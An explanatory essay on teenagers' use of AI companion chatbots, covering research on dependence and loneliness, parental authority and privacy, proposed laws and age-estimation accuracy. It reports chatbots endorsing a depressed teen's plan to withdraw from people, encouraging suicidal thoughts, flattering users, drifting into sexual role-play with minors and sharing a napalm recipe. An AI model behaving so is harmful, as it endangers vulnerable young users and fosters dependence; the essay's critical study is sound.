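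AI companies have the best data on how often their users are in distress. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. At that rate, a school with 1,000 users would have one or two such users, although the rate among teenagers may be different. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own software and doesn't show how well ChatGPT responded to those users.

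Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that when a chatbot refuses to talk and gives a helpline number, it may protect the company more than the teenager, who still needs help at that moment. They also think long pseudo-therapy with an untested chatbot is dangerous, and would like chatbots to connect teenagers with proven support. An audit that passes every reply that includes a helpline number would not distinguish replies that get a teenager to call from those that end the conversation.

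### Emotional dependence

Researchers disagree about what counts as dependence on AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some measured compulsive use, some emotional attachment, and others reliance on AI for thinking and schoolwork, often under the same name. Most surveyed participants only once, and 20 involved college or university students.

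A scale that Nagata and colleagues reproduce for doctors asks people how far they agree with 11 statements about their use of AI. One is that they feel restless when they can't use it, which could be a sign of emotional dependence. Another is that they have trouble completing work without it. A boy who can't write an essay without ChatGPT may have a problem, but his parents would be wrong to conclude from this that he is emotionally attached to it. Any headline about the share of teenagers who are "dependent on AI" therefore needs checking against the questions they were asked.

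Studies of emotional dependence on chatbots find more of it among people who are lonely, anxious in close relationships or inclined to see the chatbot as human. These links are consistent, but they can't show whether the chatbot made anyone lonely or anxious. To find that out, researchers need to follow people over time, and preferably decide at random who uses a chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the trial.

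Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of those, 14 in the Replika group had carried on using it, compared with 40 in the word-game group. By this measure, the word games were more habit-forming. But six of the 65 Replika users were still chatting with it a month later, and an average can hide a small group who become attached. The researchers also chose the app for participants, whereas teenagers who download Character.AI have usually gone looking for a character they like.

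Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and others, in which 89 people talked to a chatbot about personal matters every day and 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, so attachment and dependence are worth measuring separately.

The largest trial came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

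By the end of a month-long study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. Longer use may not have caused these differences. Participants chose how long to talk, averaging from one minute to nearly 28 minutes a day, and those with the most trouble in their lives may have talked the longest.

The results for voice and topic come closer to showing cause, because people were randomly assigned to them. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were less dependent than people who typed, and those given personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own. But people with the expressive voice talked for about six minutes a day and people who typed did so for about four, so comparing them at equal amounts of use partly undoes the random assignment. The voices' advantage also shrank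 or disappeared among people who talked for longer.

### Social displacement

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the Replika and word game groups in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendship, family and belonging) or in how people rated the effect on their relationships. The result counts against the idea that a few weeks of moderate use does most adults serious social damage, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. With about 78 people in each group, the smallest difference the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was roughly (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 78), or 0.45 standard deviations. That is larger than the fall in parental control over the teenage years (0.40), so the trial could have missed an effect that parents would notice at home.

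Fang and colleagues studied more than five times as many people. Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Because all of them used ChatGPT, the study can't show whether the chatbot contributed to either change. The researchers note that holidays or the season might explain both.

A month is also short compared with a teenager's friendship with a chatbot, which can last for years. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the share who described the chatbot as a supportive companion rose slightly, from 40.2% to 42.3%, and about 3% to 4% described it as a romantic or intimate partner in both surveys. People who used it more intensively at first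 were more likely to use it for companionship a year later.

Heavy use at the first survey predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly, through people who were still heavy users and also spent less time with others in person. Each extra standard deviation of intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each extra standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. The researchers multiplied these figures to estimate the size of the indirect link, about −0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in one person.

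Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, but they measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being together in the second survey, so someone who had lost touch with friends that year might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not take the second survey, and those who had lost interest in the app or become most absorbed in it may have been the least likely to reply. The main results adjust for age but don't give separate figures for teenagers.

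### Lonely first, or lonely afterwards

A hypothetical 14-year-old boy changes schools in September and knows nobody. In October, he starts talking to a character on a companion app every night, and by March he is lonelier than he was in the autumn. His mother finds the app in April and blames it. She may be right, since he could have spent those evenings getting to know his classmates. But he might have been even lonelier without the app, and he may have turned to it because he was already lonely. It is also possible that he started using the app because he was lonely and that using it then kept him at home.

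*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes one way both could happen. Comfort from a chatbot might make a student feel less lonely that night, but weeks of conversation without pressure might make talking to real people more uncomfortable and leave the student lonelier later. The boy's mother would then be seeing the later loneliness while he remembers the comfort.

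Surveying lonely teenagers once cannot separate these explanations. Surveying them twice helps, and psychologists often use a method called a cross-lagged model for this purpose. In a simple form, it has two equations:

- later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use
- later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness

The terms *a* and *c* account for the fact that lonely teenagers tend to stay lonely and heavy users tend to remain heavy users. If *b* is positive, heavier users became lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *d* is positive, lonelier teenagers later used chatbots more than their earlier use would predict.

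Nagata and colleagues found one study of this kind among teenagers. It was done in China and looked at anxiety and depression instead of loneliness. Teenagers who were more anxious or depressed at first were more dependent on AI later, mainly because they used it to escape their feelings or find company. Being dependent on AI at first did not predict worse mental health later.

This study is the most relevant evidence available, and it counts against the simplest explanation, that chatbots make healthy teenagers ill, but it doesn't rule out harm. One study in one country can miss a slow effect, and this one measured dependence on AI in general rather than nightly conversations with a companion. A lasting difference between teenagers, such as an unhappy home, could also produce a link between distress and later AI use even if neither causes the other. Nagata and colleagues conclude that effects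 may run both ways and that most of the research cannot show which comes first.

De Freitas regards the OpenAI and MIT trial and a 12-month study by Folk and Dunn as the strongest evidence that companions worsen social skills or replace human company, but neither had a comparison group that used no AI. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve a proper trial among teenagers, since it would mean assigning some 14-year-olds to a romantic chatbot for a year.

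Company policy changes sometimes create comparison groups by accident. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, 17-year-olds lost their companions while 18-year-olds kept theirs. Surveys of both groups before and after the change could have been used to compare how their friendships and moods changed. Minors who had lied about their age would make the comparison less accurate, but it would still be better evidence than another survey of lonely people.

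### Comfort

The evidence that chatbots can comfort people is stronger than the evidence that they cause harm, at least over short periods and among adults. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, some of them his own, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. The relief returned each day over a week of use but did not build up.

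Human contact may still help more. In one study, texting daily with a randomly chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a companion chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly face to face, which may have given them an advantage, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The study is a reason for a teenager to text a friend rather than a chatbot, but some teenagers have no friend to text.

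Lonely people may gain the most from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher well-being, and the link was strongest among the loneliest. The same article cites research in which intensive companion use was associated with lower well-being among people who confided a great deal and had little human support. Both findings can be true if a chatbot helps lonely people who use it a little but does less for those who have come to rely on it.

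In the RAND survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, 91.7% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot rated it as helpful, according to HealthDay (2026). This shows that they liked the advice, but not that it was good. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they trusted it more. A girl might therefore honestly rate a conversation as very helpful even if it led her to lose a friend.

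Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and distinguished therapeutic chatbots from open-ended companions. The best evidence of benefit is for therapeutic chatbots, which specialists design for treatment and which can relieve symptoms in the short term. Evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness for long is still limited. When a company defends a romantic companion by citing trials of a therapy program, those trials tested a different product.

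### Rehearsal

Some teenagers have described practising with a chatbot before approaching a real person, and a few experiments suggest that this could work. De Freitas reports that in a six-week trial he helped to run, college students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university, compared with students who did not get the app. Unlike most of the apps that teenagers choose, this one was designed to improve well-being.

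In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the Replika group had a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word game group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale of 1 to 5) and after two. The difference had disappeared by the third week. Someone who wants company could go out to meet people or return to the app, and the trial did not find that this wish changed anyone's social life.

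Participants who saw Replika as more human were also more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with others. This might be because practice carries over when a conversation feels real, or equally because people who warmed to Replika tended to credit it with benefits in general. Scores on the social health scale did not vary with how human participants thought it was, which favours the second explanation.

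The value of rehearsing with a chatbot also depends on how much it resembles a person. In Education Week (2025), Robbie Torney, senior director of AI programs at Common Sense Media, warned that teenagers who think of a companion as a friend see only "a version of a friendship that is always agreeable". No trial has tested whether teenagers who practise on a chatbot become better at apologising, accepting a refusal or asking someone out, though this would be easier to study than dependence. A researcher could have half of a group of shy 16-year-olds rehearse an awkward conversation with a chatbot, then compare how the real conversations went for each half.

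### Somebody to tell

A chatbot may matter most to a teenager who would otherwise tell nobody. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote without being prompted that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Asking directly might have produced a larger number. But nobody can know what would have happened to those 30 without the app, and the students surveyed were unusually lonely (90%, compared with 53% in similar student populations).

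These 30 students, or 3%, aren't comparable with the 13.0% of teenagers who told Hinduja and Patchin that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The groups used different products and answered different questions, and the students raised the subject unprompted while the teenagers ticked a box. Both kinds of report are plausible, and the same chatbot could have been responsible for some of each.

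Thorn (2026), an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, found in its annual survey of 9- to 17-year-olds that some also turn to chatbots after sexual experiences online that they find hard to discuss. They use the chatbots to get advice or reassurance, or even to disclose what happened. Thorn also points out that fear or shame keeps some children silent.

Suppose someone online is threatening to publish a 13-year-old's photographs, and she is too ashamed to tell her father, so she tells a chatbot. If the chatbot explains that she has done nothing wrong and helps her work out how to tell him, her father learns about threats he might never have heard of. If it only soothes her, she may feel better for a night while the threats continue. Schleider and Morris's bridge describes the first reply well. Counting how many children ask chatbots for help can't show which reply they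 get.

### Relationships with parents

Very little of this research concerns parents. Guingrich and Graziano asked adults how far the chatbot had helped or harmed their "relationships with family or friends", so the answers don't separate parents from friends. Fang and colleagues' measure of time with other people also combined family with friends. If a teenager stopped talking to her parents but talked to her friends as much as ever, the change would barely show up in either measure.

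A few studies look at families as a possible cause of heavy use. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported more emotional abuse were more dependent on AI, and that anxiety accounted for a small part of the link. They may have wanted a predictable listener who did not judge them, but the researchers did not measure why they used AI. The abuse also did not necessarily come from parents. Dagnino and colleagues' review mentions a study of parents' own phone use and AI dependence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, children who preferred the caring chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents.

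If family trouble comes first, a teenager's use of a chatbot may be a sign that her relationship with her parents has already weakened. Taking the chatbot away would then remove a comfort without restoring the relationship. The same difficulty applies to the boy who changed school, though he is lonely at school rather than at home.

Parents may also be able to reduce some harms. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of young people in Mexico in which those who used more generative AI were less satisfied with their bodies, and parental mediation had a protective effect. This is somewhat encouraging, but because the study concerns body image rather than companionship, it gives parents little guidance on how to respond to a teenager's romantic relationship with a chatbot.

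No study seems to have followed teenagers over time to measure whether they tell their parents less after they start confiding in a chatbot. Psychologists already have the tools to measure this, since they have been studying disclosure and secrecy among teenagers for more than 20 years.

The most direct evidence about chatbots and families comes from an audit described by Nagata and colleagues, in which researchers played a depressed adolescent who planned to withdraw from other people and talk only to AI companions. Ninety percent of the companion and emotional support chatbots they tested supported the plan. No real teenagers took part, so we don't know how many would have followed the advice, but a parent who heard the same plan would probably have objected.

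## How far parents' authority over teenage relationships should reach

If a girl told a chatbot that she planned to give up her friends and talk only to AI companions, most parents would want to know. Experiments can't settle whether parents should have the authority to find out, or how they should do it. A common view is that parents should have the same say over a relationship with a chatbot as over one with a person.

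1. Parents have a rightful say over their teenager's relationships with other people.

2. They have it because it protects the teenager, because raising a child matters to them, or because families may pass on their values.

3. A relationship with a chatbot affects the same things.

4. Nothing about a chatbot makes oversight less justified, or more harmful, than it is with a person.

If all four claims are true, parents should have the same say over a teenager's AI companion as over a boyfriend or girlfriend. The parents of a 16-year-old usually know that she has a boyfriend and who he is, and they can ban him from the house, but they don't normally get a record of everything the couple say to each other. Equal treatment would therefore let parents know about an AI companion and stop its use, but not read the conversations. Anyone who wants parents to read them has to show that chatbots call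 for more oversight than people do.

### Where the authority comes from

Parents give their children orders that nobody may give another adult. Robert Noggle points out in *Special Agents* that we would call this relationship oppressive if the child were an adult, so it needs a justification.

The most widely accepted justification for parents' authority is that it serves the child's interests. The philosopher Adam Swift, in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, argues that children need a few particular adults who love them and have authority over them. From those adults they learn self-control, empathy, and eventually how to run their own lives. A parent is therefore a fiduciary, someone who holds power for another person's benefit. Parents have the rights they need for that relationship to work. As the child grows, the same role requires them to hold back so that she learns to trust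 her own judgment.

*Family Values Reconsidered* (Brighouse and Swift, 2017), a reply to critics of their book *Family Values*, lists five interests that parents serve: a child's physical, cognitive, emotional and moral development, and the quality of childhood itself. An AI companion can affect all five, for instance by keeping a boy awake or by agreeing that his sister deserved what he said to her. It is therefore easy to accept that chatbots affect the same interests as human relationships, though there is little evidence on how much harm or good they do.

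Parents also have an interest of their own. Swift imagines robots that could raise children as well as parents do, or slightly better. He thinks people could still reasonably refuse to hand the job over, because caring for a child is a large part of what makes many adults' lives go well. A father whose daughter takes her troubles to a chatbot may feel he has lost a little of this, even if its advice is better than his.

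His loss gives him very little authority, though. On Swift's account, the adult's interest explains why people may be parents, but it has no bearing on what they may do to their children. A review of *Family Values* notes that the parent's interest, as the book defines it, is an interest in a relationship that is good for the child. This leaves the parent with nothing to weigh against the child's interest. The father can ask his daughter to talk to him more, but missing her confidences doesn't entitle him to demand them.

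The third justification gives parents much more authority. The legal scholar Charles Fried, quoted in Crooked Timber's *What's so great about the family anyway?* (2008), held that parents' right to run their own lives extends to forming their child's values and life plan. Some American conservatives object to chatbots in a similar spirit. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in support of the CHATBOT Act, a bill to give parents more control, Concerned Women for America complains that chatbots expose minors to "false gender ideology" as well as sexual content. On Fried's view, a company whose chatbot talks to a boy about sex or God every night without his parents' permission has wronged them even if he comes to no harm.

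Swift objects that children are other people, and the freedom to live by one's own beliefs doesn't extend to deciding somebody else's. He and Brighouse still think parents may show their children what they care about, and may take them to church to share it, because nobody can be close to a child while hiding what matters most to them. They say parents must also teach honesty and respect for others. It is harder to say whether parents may set out to make a child adopt their own religion or politics, and Brighouse and Swift admit that their book was unclear about it.

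Parents who accept Swift's limits still have a complaint against a chatbot company. He allows parents to influence a child's values because influence comes with a loving relationship that the child needs. The company has no such relationship with the child and owes her no such care, so it has an even weaker claim to shape her values than a parent who goes too far.

### Capacity, privacy and an open future

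Article 5 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which the United States has not ratified, requires states to respect parents' right and duty to guide their children "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Parents guide the child in using her own rights, and should do so less as she becomes able to use them alone. A rule that treats everyone under 18 alike fits this principle badly.

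Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy and correspondence. CRIN's *Article 16*, a commentary by a children's rights organisation, warns that children are especially exposed to such interference because adults have power over them in so many situations. Prohibiting "arbitrary" interference seems to leave room for parents to step in when they have a good reason. A mother who reads her daughter's conversations because the girl has stopped eating could explain her reason to her more easily than a father who reads them every Sunday out of habit.

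In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explains how the convention applies to digital life. The committee asks states to teach parents about online risks and the need to respect their children's growing autonomy and privacy. It also says that digital devices should not replace contact between children and their parents, which gives parents a reason to worry about a chatbot that replaces that contact.

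Another limit comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". A baby can't yet use the right to walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate it in advance. Feinberg thought adults hold many such rights in trust for a child until she can use them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) notes that the trustee protects children partly from themselves and presumably also from their parents.

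This idea can support either side in a dispute over a chatbot. Parents who let a 14-year-old drop every friend for an AI girlfriend may be narrowing his future. Parents who allow him no private conversation may be narrowing it too, since he will leave home without having managed a relationship himself.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum doubts that the right can settle any such dispute. Keeping every option open is impossible, and keeping a reasonable range open requires some other principle to pick out the options that matter, so that principle would settle the dispute. He also rejects the step from future autonomy to present rights, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend his pen, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. Millum's criticism seems correct for a case like this one.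 The right to an open future rules out extremes, such as cutting a teenager off from everyone, but it doesn't determine whether parents should let their daughter have an AI boyfriend at 15.

Doctors have a practical way of deciding what to tell teenagers' parents. Many see an adolescent patient alone for part of a visit, and explain beforehand that they will keep what she tells them private unless she or someone else is in serious danger. A girl who expects the doctor to tell her parents may not go. Many American states let minors consent to tests and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. In Britain's *Gillick* case in 1985, the country's highest court ruled that a doctor could give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice without telling her parents if she understood the advice well enough.

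A rule for chatbots modelled on doctors' confidentiality would keep conversations private by default, make an exception for danger and require telling the teenager about the exception in advance. But parents accept a doctor's confidentiality because the doctor has training, professional duties and a licence that can be revoked, and a chatbot has none of these. A promise of privacy would protect teenagers rather than the company only if the company took on some equivalent duties.

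### The other party is a chatbot

A mother who reads her daughter's messages with a boyfriend also reads his, though neither he nor his parents agreed to that. This is one of the better objections to reading a teenager's messages, and it is weaker when the other party is a chatbot. It still applies to some extent, because teenagers who confide in a chatbot often talk about their friends. A mother who reads the conversation may learn that her daughter's best friend is pregnant before the friend's own mother does. The daughter's own privacy matters as much with a chatbot as with a boyfriend.

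In one way, talking to a chatbot is more private than talking to a boyfriend, because much of it is thinking aloud. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, points out in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) that the government doesn't require a parent's permission before a 17-year-old borrows a library book or searches Google. EFF sees no reason to require it when she asks an AI assistant the same question. This argument is about what the law should require, and parents may still make their own rules about books. But most would think it wrong to read a 17-year-old's diary without a serious reason.

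A teenager's conversations with a chatbot resemble a diary only in what she writes. A company's product generates the replies, which can flatter her or urge her to stay longer, and the product has no claim to privacy. Parents therefore have a strong claim to know how the chatbot talks to people of their daughter's age and a much weaker claim to read what she tells it. The two are hard to separate in a transcript, since a reply usually reveals the question. But parents can learn a good deal about a chatbot without opening her account, by reading published rules and independent tests or trying the character themselves.

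The company's commercial interest strengthens the case for overseeing it. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney told a Senate committee in September 2025 that platforms expose young people to harm and "profit from their emotional dependency" (Torney, 2025). A teenage boyfriend may be selfish, but he doesn't make more money when his partner spends more time with him. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants states to ban companies from profiling children for commercial purposes and from using emotional analytics to promote products to them.

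None of this shows that parents should do the monitoring. They can't inspect how a company trains its model, and it would be odd to ask millions of families to check the same product separately. Giving parents more to read may even mean that the company stores more data about their children. EFF warns that a full record of teenagers' conversations, kept for parents to review, would attract hackers and people involved in lawsuits. When Pennsylvania's House passed a chatbot safety bill in September 2026, the Republican Jason Ortitay objected that companies would keep a record that the person typing was a child, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

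### Three cases

A 13-year-old girl begins an adventure story with a character on a companion app, and within a week the story has turned sexual. Her parents should know that this happened, which app it was on, and whether the character continued after she tried to stop. She is young, the risk is serious, and they would expect to be told if an older boy had been writing to her in the same way. If she steered the story there out of curiosity, they still have reason to know, but it should affect how they talk to her about it.

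The parents have one good reason to look at the messages, which is to make sure the other party was a chatbot. Some parents on Reddit could not tell. Reading every line after that would embarrass their daughter and might teach her to delete her messages next time. The company's responsibility comes first. It should have stopped the scene itself, and alerting the parents afterwards doesn't make up for letting it continue.

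A 15-year-old boy has told only a chatbot that he is gay. His father has said that he would not have a gay son in the house. Parents' authority exists for the child's benefit, and this boy could lose his home if his parents found out. On Swift's account, they have no claim to this information. On Fried's view, they might say that they need it to bring him up according to their beliefs. But a right to pass on values is a right to talk to him about them, which they can do without knowing what he told the chatbot.

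The design of parental tools matters greatly to a boy who hides his sexuality from his parents, because a company can't tell a hostile home from a loving one. Even a weekly list of topics could reveal his secret. If he wrote that his father would kill him for it, an emergency alert sent to his father could reveal it too. The safest rule for him would leave sexuality out of reports to parents and send warnings about danger at home to a trained person outside the home. He should decide who else knows, and a counsellor, an aunt or a friend's mother would be a better confidant than an app whose owner keeps the transcript.

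In the third case, a 17-year-old girl wants to tell her mother that she will not apply to the university where both her parents studied. She practises with a chatbot for several evenings and asks it to play her mother at her most annoyed. Nobody else needs to know about this. Her mother will hear the news anyway, and reading the rehearsals first would take away the girl's chance to choose the moment and the words. The girl will be an adult within a year, and her parents have been preparing her to make this kind of decision.

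Her mother would still have a legitimate interest in how the chatbot played its part. If it kept telling the girl that her parents would never understand and that there was no point in talking to them, it would discourage the conversation she was trying to have. Testers posing as 17-year-olds could find that fault in the product without reading her messages. The answer would change if she were rehearsing a talk about a boyfriend who hit her, because the danger would matter more than the rehearsal.

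### Bans, parental tools and privacy

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions and asks for age checks stronger than typing in a date of birth. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids’ Friends*, which sets out Common Sense Media's case, distinguishes companions from tools such as ChatGPT because companions put acting like a friend first. The position has support from left and right. Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) reports that a coalition including Jonathan Haidt's group The Anxious Generation, the conservative think tank American Compass and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called humanlike companions dangerous by design. On this view, a parent's permission shouldn't matter, just as it doesn't when a shop refuses to sell a child cigarettes.

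The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, replies that bans cover products they weren't meant to and take decisions away from families. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that the CHAT Act, a bill aimed at companions, would also cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and even Siri. ITIF would rather have companies disclose what kinds of conversation their companions may engage in and let parents adjust the settings. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, adds that families differ in how they approach technology and children differ in what they need. Unlike a ban, parents' settings can reflect those differences.

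Each side is right about a weakness in the other's position. Teenagers confide in both ChatGPT and Character.AI, so a ban on companion apps alone would miss many of the conversations that worry Common Sense Media. A ban that also covered ChatGPT would take away homework help. But parental settings do nothing for a teenager whose parents, like many in the Pew survey, don't know she uses a chatbot. Torney told the senators that minor tweaks and voluntary commitments would not be enough.

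EFF opposes the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off AI companions, because it found no way in the bill for parents to consent or for users to appeal a mistaken age estimate. It also opposes the CHATBOT Act because the bill would require every chatbot company to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would let parents of a teenager decline that option and simply give consent. EFF answers that every family would still have to go through the consent process, and that parents who want such monitoring should be free to choose services that offer it.

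Civil liberties groups disagree about a third kind of law, which would put duties on companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) endorses Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors in chatbots, training on their data, and manipulative features that keep them talking. The digital rights group Public Knowledge also likes the bill, because it does not require age checks, according to SAN's *The privacy paradox*. EFF expects companies to check everyone's age anyway to find out which users the law protects, and would instead give all users the same privacy.

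EFF's alternative would bar companies from flattering or profiling anyone to hold their attention, so parents wouldn't have to catch a company doing this to their child. EFF hardly mentions this advantage in its campaign. The law would be harder to pass, since adults would lose features that some of them pay for.

### Experts and young people

Researchers and clinicians are divided too, though less evenly. Children and Screens' *Should Parental Permission Be Required for Minors to Use AI Companions?* reports that seven of nine experts voted to require a parent's consent for everyone under 18. Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician, said that parents sign consent forms for school trips that probably carry less risk than AI companions. Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University expected the requirement to start useful conversations at home.

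The two dissenters had different objections. Ellen Wartella of Northwestern University thought 18 was much too old and suggested 12 or 13. Desmond Patton of the University of Pennsylvania warned that a blanket rule can replace those conversations, and that cutting off access often leads to secrecy. He mentioned young people who, like the 15-year-old boy, need a private first step before coming out. Patton would have families talk first and then opt in, with strong safeguards on by default.

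Hale and Patton predict opposite outcomes after a parent is asked for permission. Research on disclosure gives Patton some support, since parents' questions did not predict that teenagers would tell them more later. Hale has a stronger case on whether parents know about the relationship, because a parent who has signed a form at least knows that the app exists. The vote shows what nine people thought when there was little research. Marc Potenza of Yale University, who was in the majority, urged caution partly because the effects on young people were poorly understood.

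Young people have had less say than any of these groups. *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, by Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, reports on a series of sessions with an advisory group aged 16 to 24. The members thought AI romance could be harmful but was unlikely to happen to them or their friends. They worried more about relying on AI for emotional support, trusting answers that sound expert, and losing skills. Many had turned to AI when they had something difficult to say because it felt lower-stakes than talking to a parent, teacher or doctor.

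Reinecke and colleagues are puzzled that a British 17-year-old may legally have sex and consent to medical treatment but, under the government's plan, could not role-play a romance with a chatbot. They suspect that the government is treating such role-play like pornography, and they ask it to say so and give its evidence. For under-16s, they would restrict design features that make any AI system seem human or hold users' attention, whether or not the system is romantic. Their advisers were few, and some were well into adulthood, so a lonely 13-year-old might well have ranked the risks differently.

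Other young people want more protection. In Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, a New York teenager, Samara G., urges Congress not to block state laws on AI and describes a companion that shared a recipe for napalm. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives*, by academics and a high school student, argues that policies for young people will fail unless young people help design them. It would be particularly useful to ask teenagers what should trigger a message to their parents, because they know best which alerts would make them stop talking.

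### Schools and communities

Other adults besides parents have a stake in a teenager's relationships. Article 5 of the convention also mentions members of the extended family or community, where local custom gives them a role. *Digital Companions, Real Consequences*, by the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues that developers, legislators, trusted adults and educators share a duty of care towards young chatbot users.

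The philosopher Daniel Weinstock goes further and would have schools do much of the work of making children independent. He argues that state-regulated schools can do this as long as they don't simply repeat the values of the home. Brighouse and Swift agree that a school should offer something different from home, through the friends children make there and the adults they come to admire. But they point out that teachers tend to share the outlook of the surrounding population, already struggle to teach the basics, and can't undo the influence of parents who are determined to resist.

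Schools have one clear advantage over parents in the case of AI companions because teachers see teenagers together every day. A teacher may notice that a boy has begun eating lunch alone, which his parents can't see from home. A school counsellor can also be the trained adult outside the home whom a gay 15-year-old needs. Both can help without reading a teenager's messages to an AI companion.

A school would be making a mistake if it read its pupils' conversations with AI companions. It would see into their private lives in a way most parents would resent, and it might pass what it found to a parent who should not have it. Some schools may already see these conversations through monitoring software on the devices they issue. A school that uses such software needs to decide, before the software flags a conversation about being gay, who on the staff will see it and whether anyone will call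 the parents.

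## How a service finds out that a user is a minor

Character.AI can close open-ended chat to teenagers, and OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from flirting with them, only if each company knows which of its users are under 18. Companies find out through age assurance, which ranges from asking for a date of birth to checking a passport. Large services often combine several methods.

Any method can mistake an adult for a teenager or a teenager for an adult. A 25-year-old who is treated as a teenager soon notices that features have disappeared and complains. A 15-year-old who is treated as an adult has no reason to complain, and her parents will probably never hear about it. Companies therefore learn much more about the adults they misjudge than about the teenagers.

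### Asking for a date of birth

The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth and accept the answer. In 2025, according to the radio station KPUG, people opening a ChatGPT account only had to enter a birthdate that made them at least 13, and ChatGPT did not verify it.

Nearly all errors in users' stated ages make them seem older than they are. Few adults claim to be 15, but a 15-year-old may have good reason to claim to be 18, and the reason gets stronger as a service withholds more from minors. A small lie also matters more over time, because a ten-year-old who says she is 13 to open an account will be listed as 18 when she is 15.

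Many teenagers do give their real age, as the 2.1 million Character.AI accounts registered to minors suggest, though many of those users may have signed up before there was any disadvantage to being honest.

A company may also know more about a user's age than the birthdate the user entered. Georgetown Law (2025) examined how Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI could tell that a user was a minor, and identified five practices, one involving age-related data in network traffic. The researchers wanted to know what it would mean for a platform to "willfully disregard" a user's age, a phrase from Colorado's privacy law.

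### Estimating age from a face

In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie, and software trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates the user's age, for example as 19.4 years. The service then compares the estimate with a cut-off. The software doesn't need to identify the user and can work without storing the picture. Minors whose estimates are above the cut-off get the adult service, while adults whose estimates are below it can usually show a document instead.

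The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit for estimating age from photographs of faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) covered six algorithms, and an August 2025 update covered 33. On photographs from immigration offices, the best algorithms misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by a little over two years on average, and the worst by almost six.

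The errors that matter most for child safety are large overestimates of a minor's age, and an average doesn't show how common they are. Depending on the algorithm, between 1.9% and 52.2% of 17-year-olds were estimated to be 25 or older. A company that promises to check ages "with a selfie" could be using an algorithm from either end of that range.

Younger teenagers are easier to recognise as minors. The newest algorithm in the update from Yoti, a British identity company, judged 1% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older. Its errors also varied with sex and place of birth. Among 17-year-olds, it made this error for 12% of girls from East Asia, 2% of boys from East Asia and 0.6% of boys from Eastern Europe.

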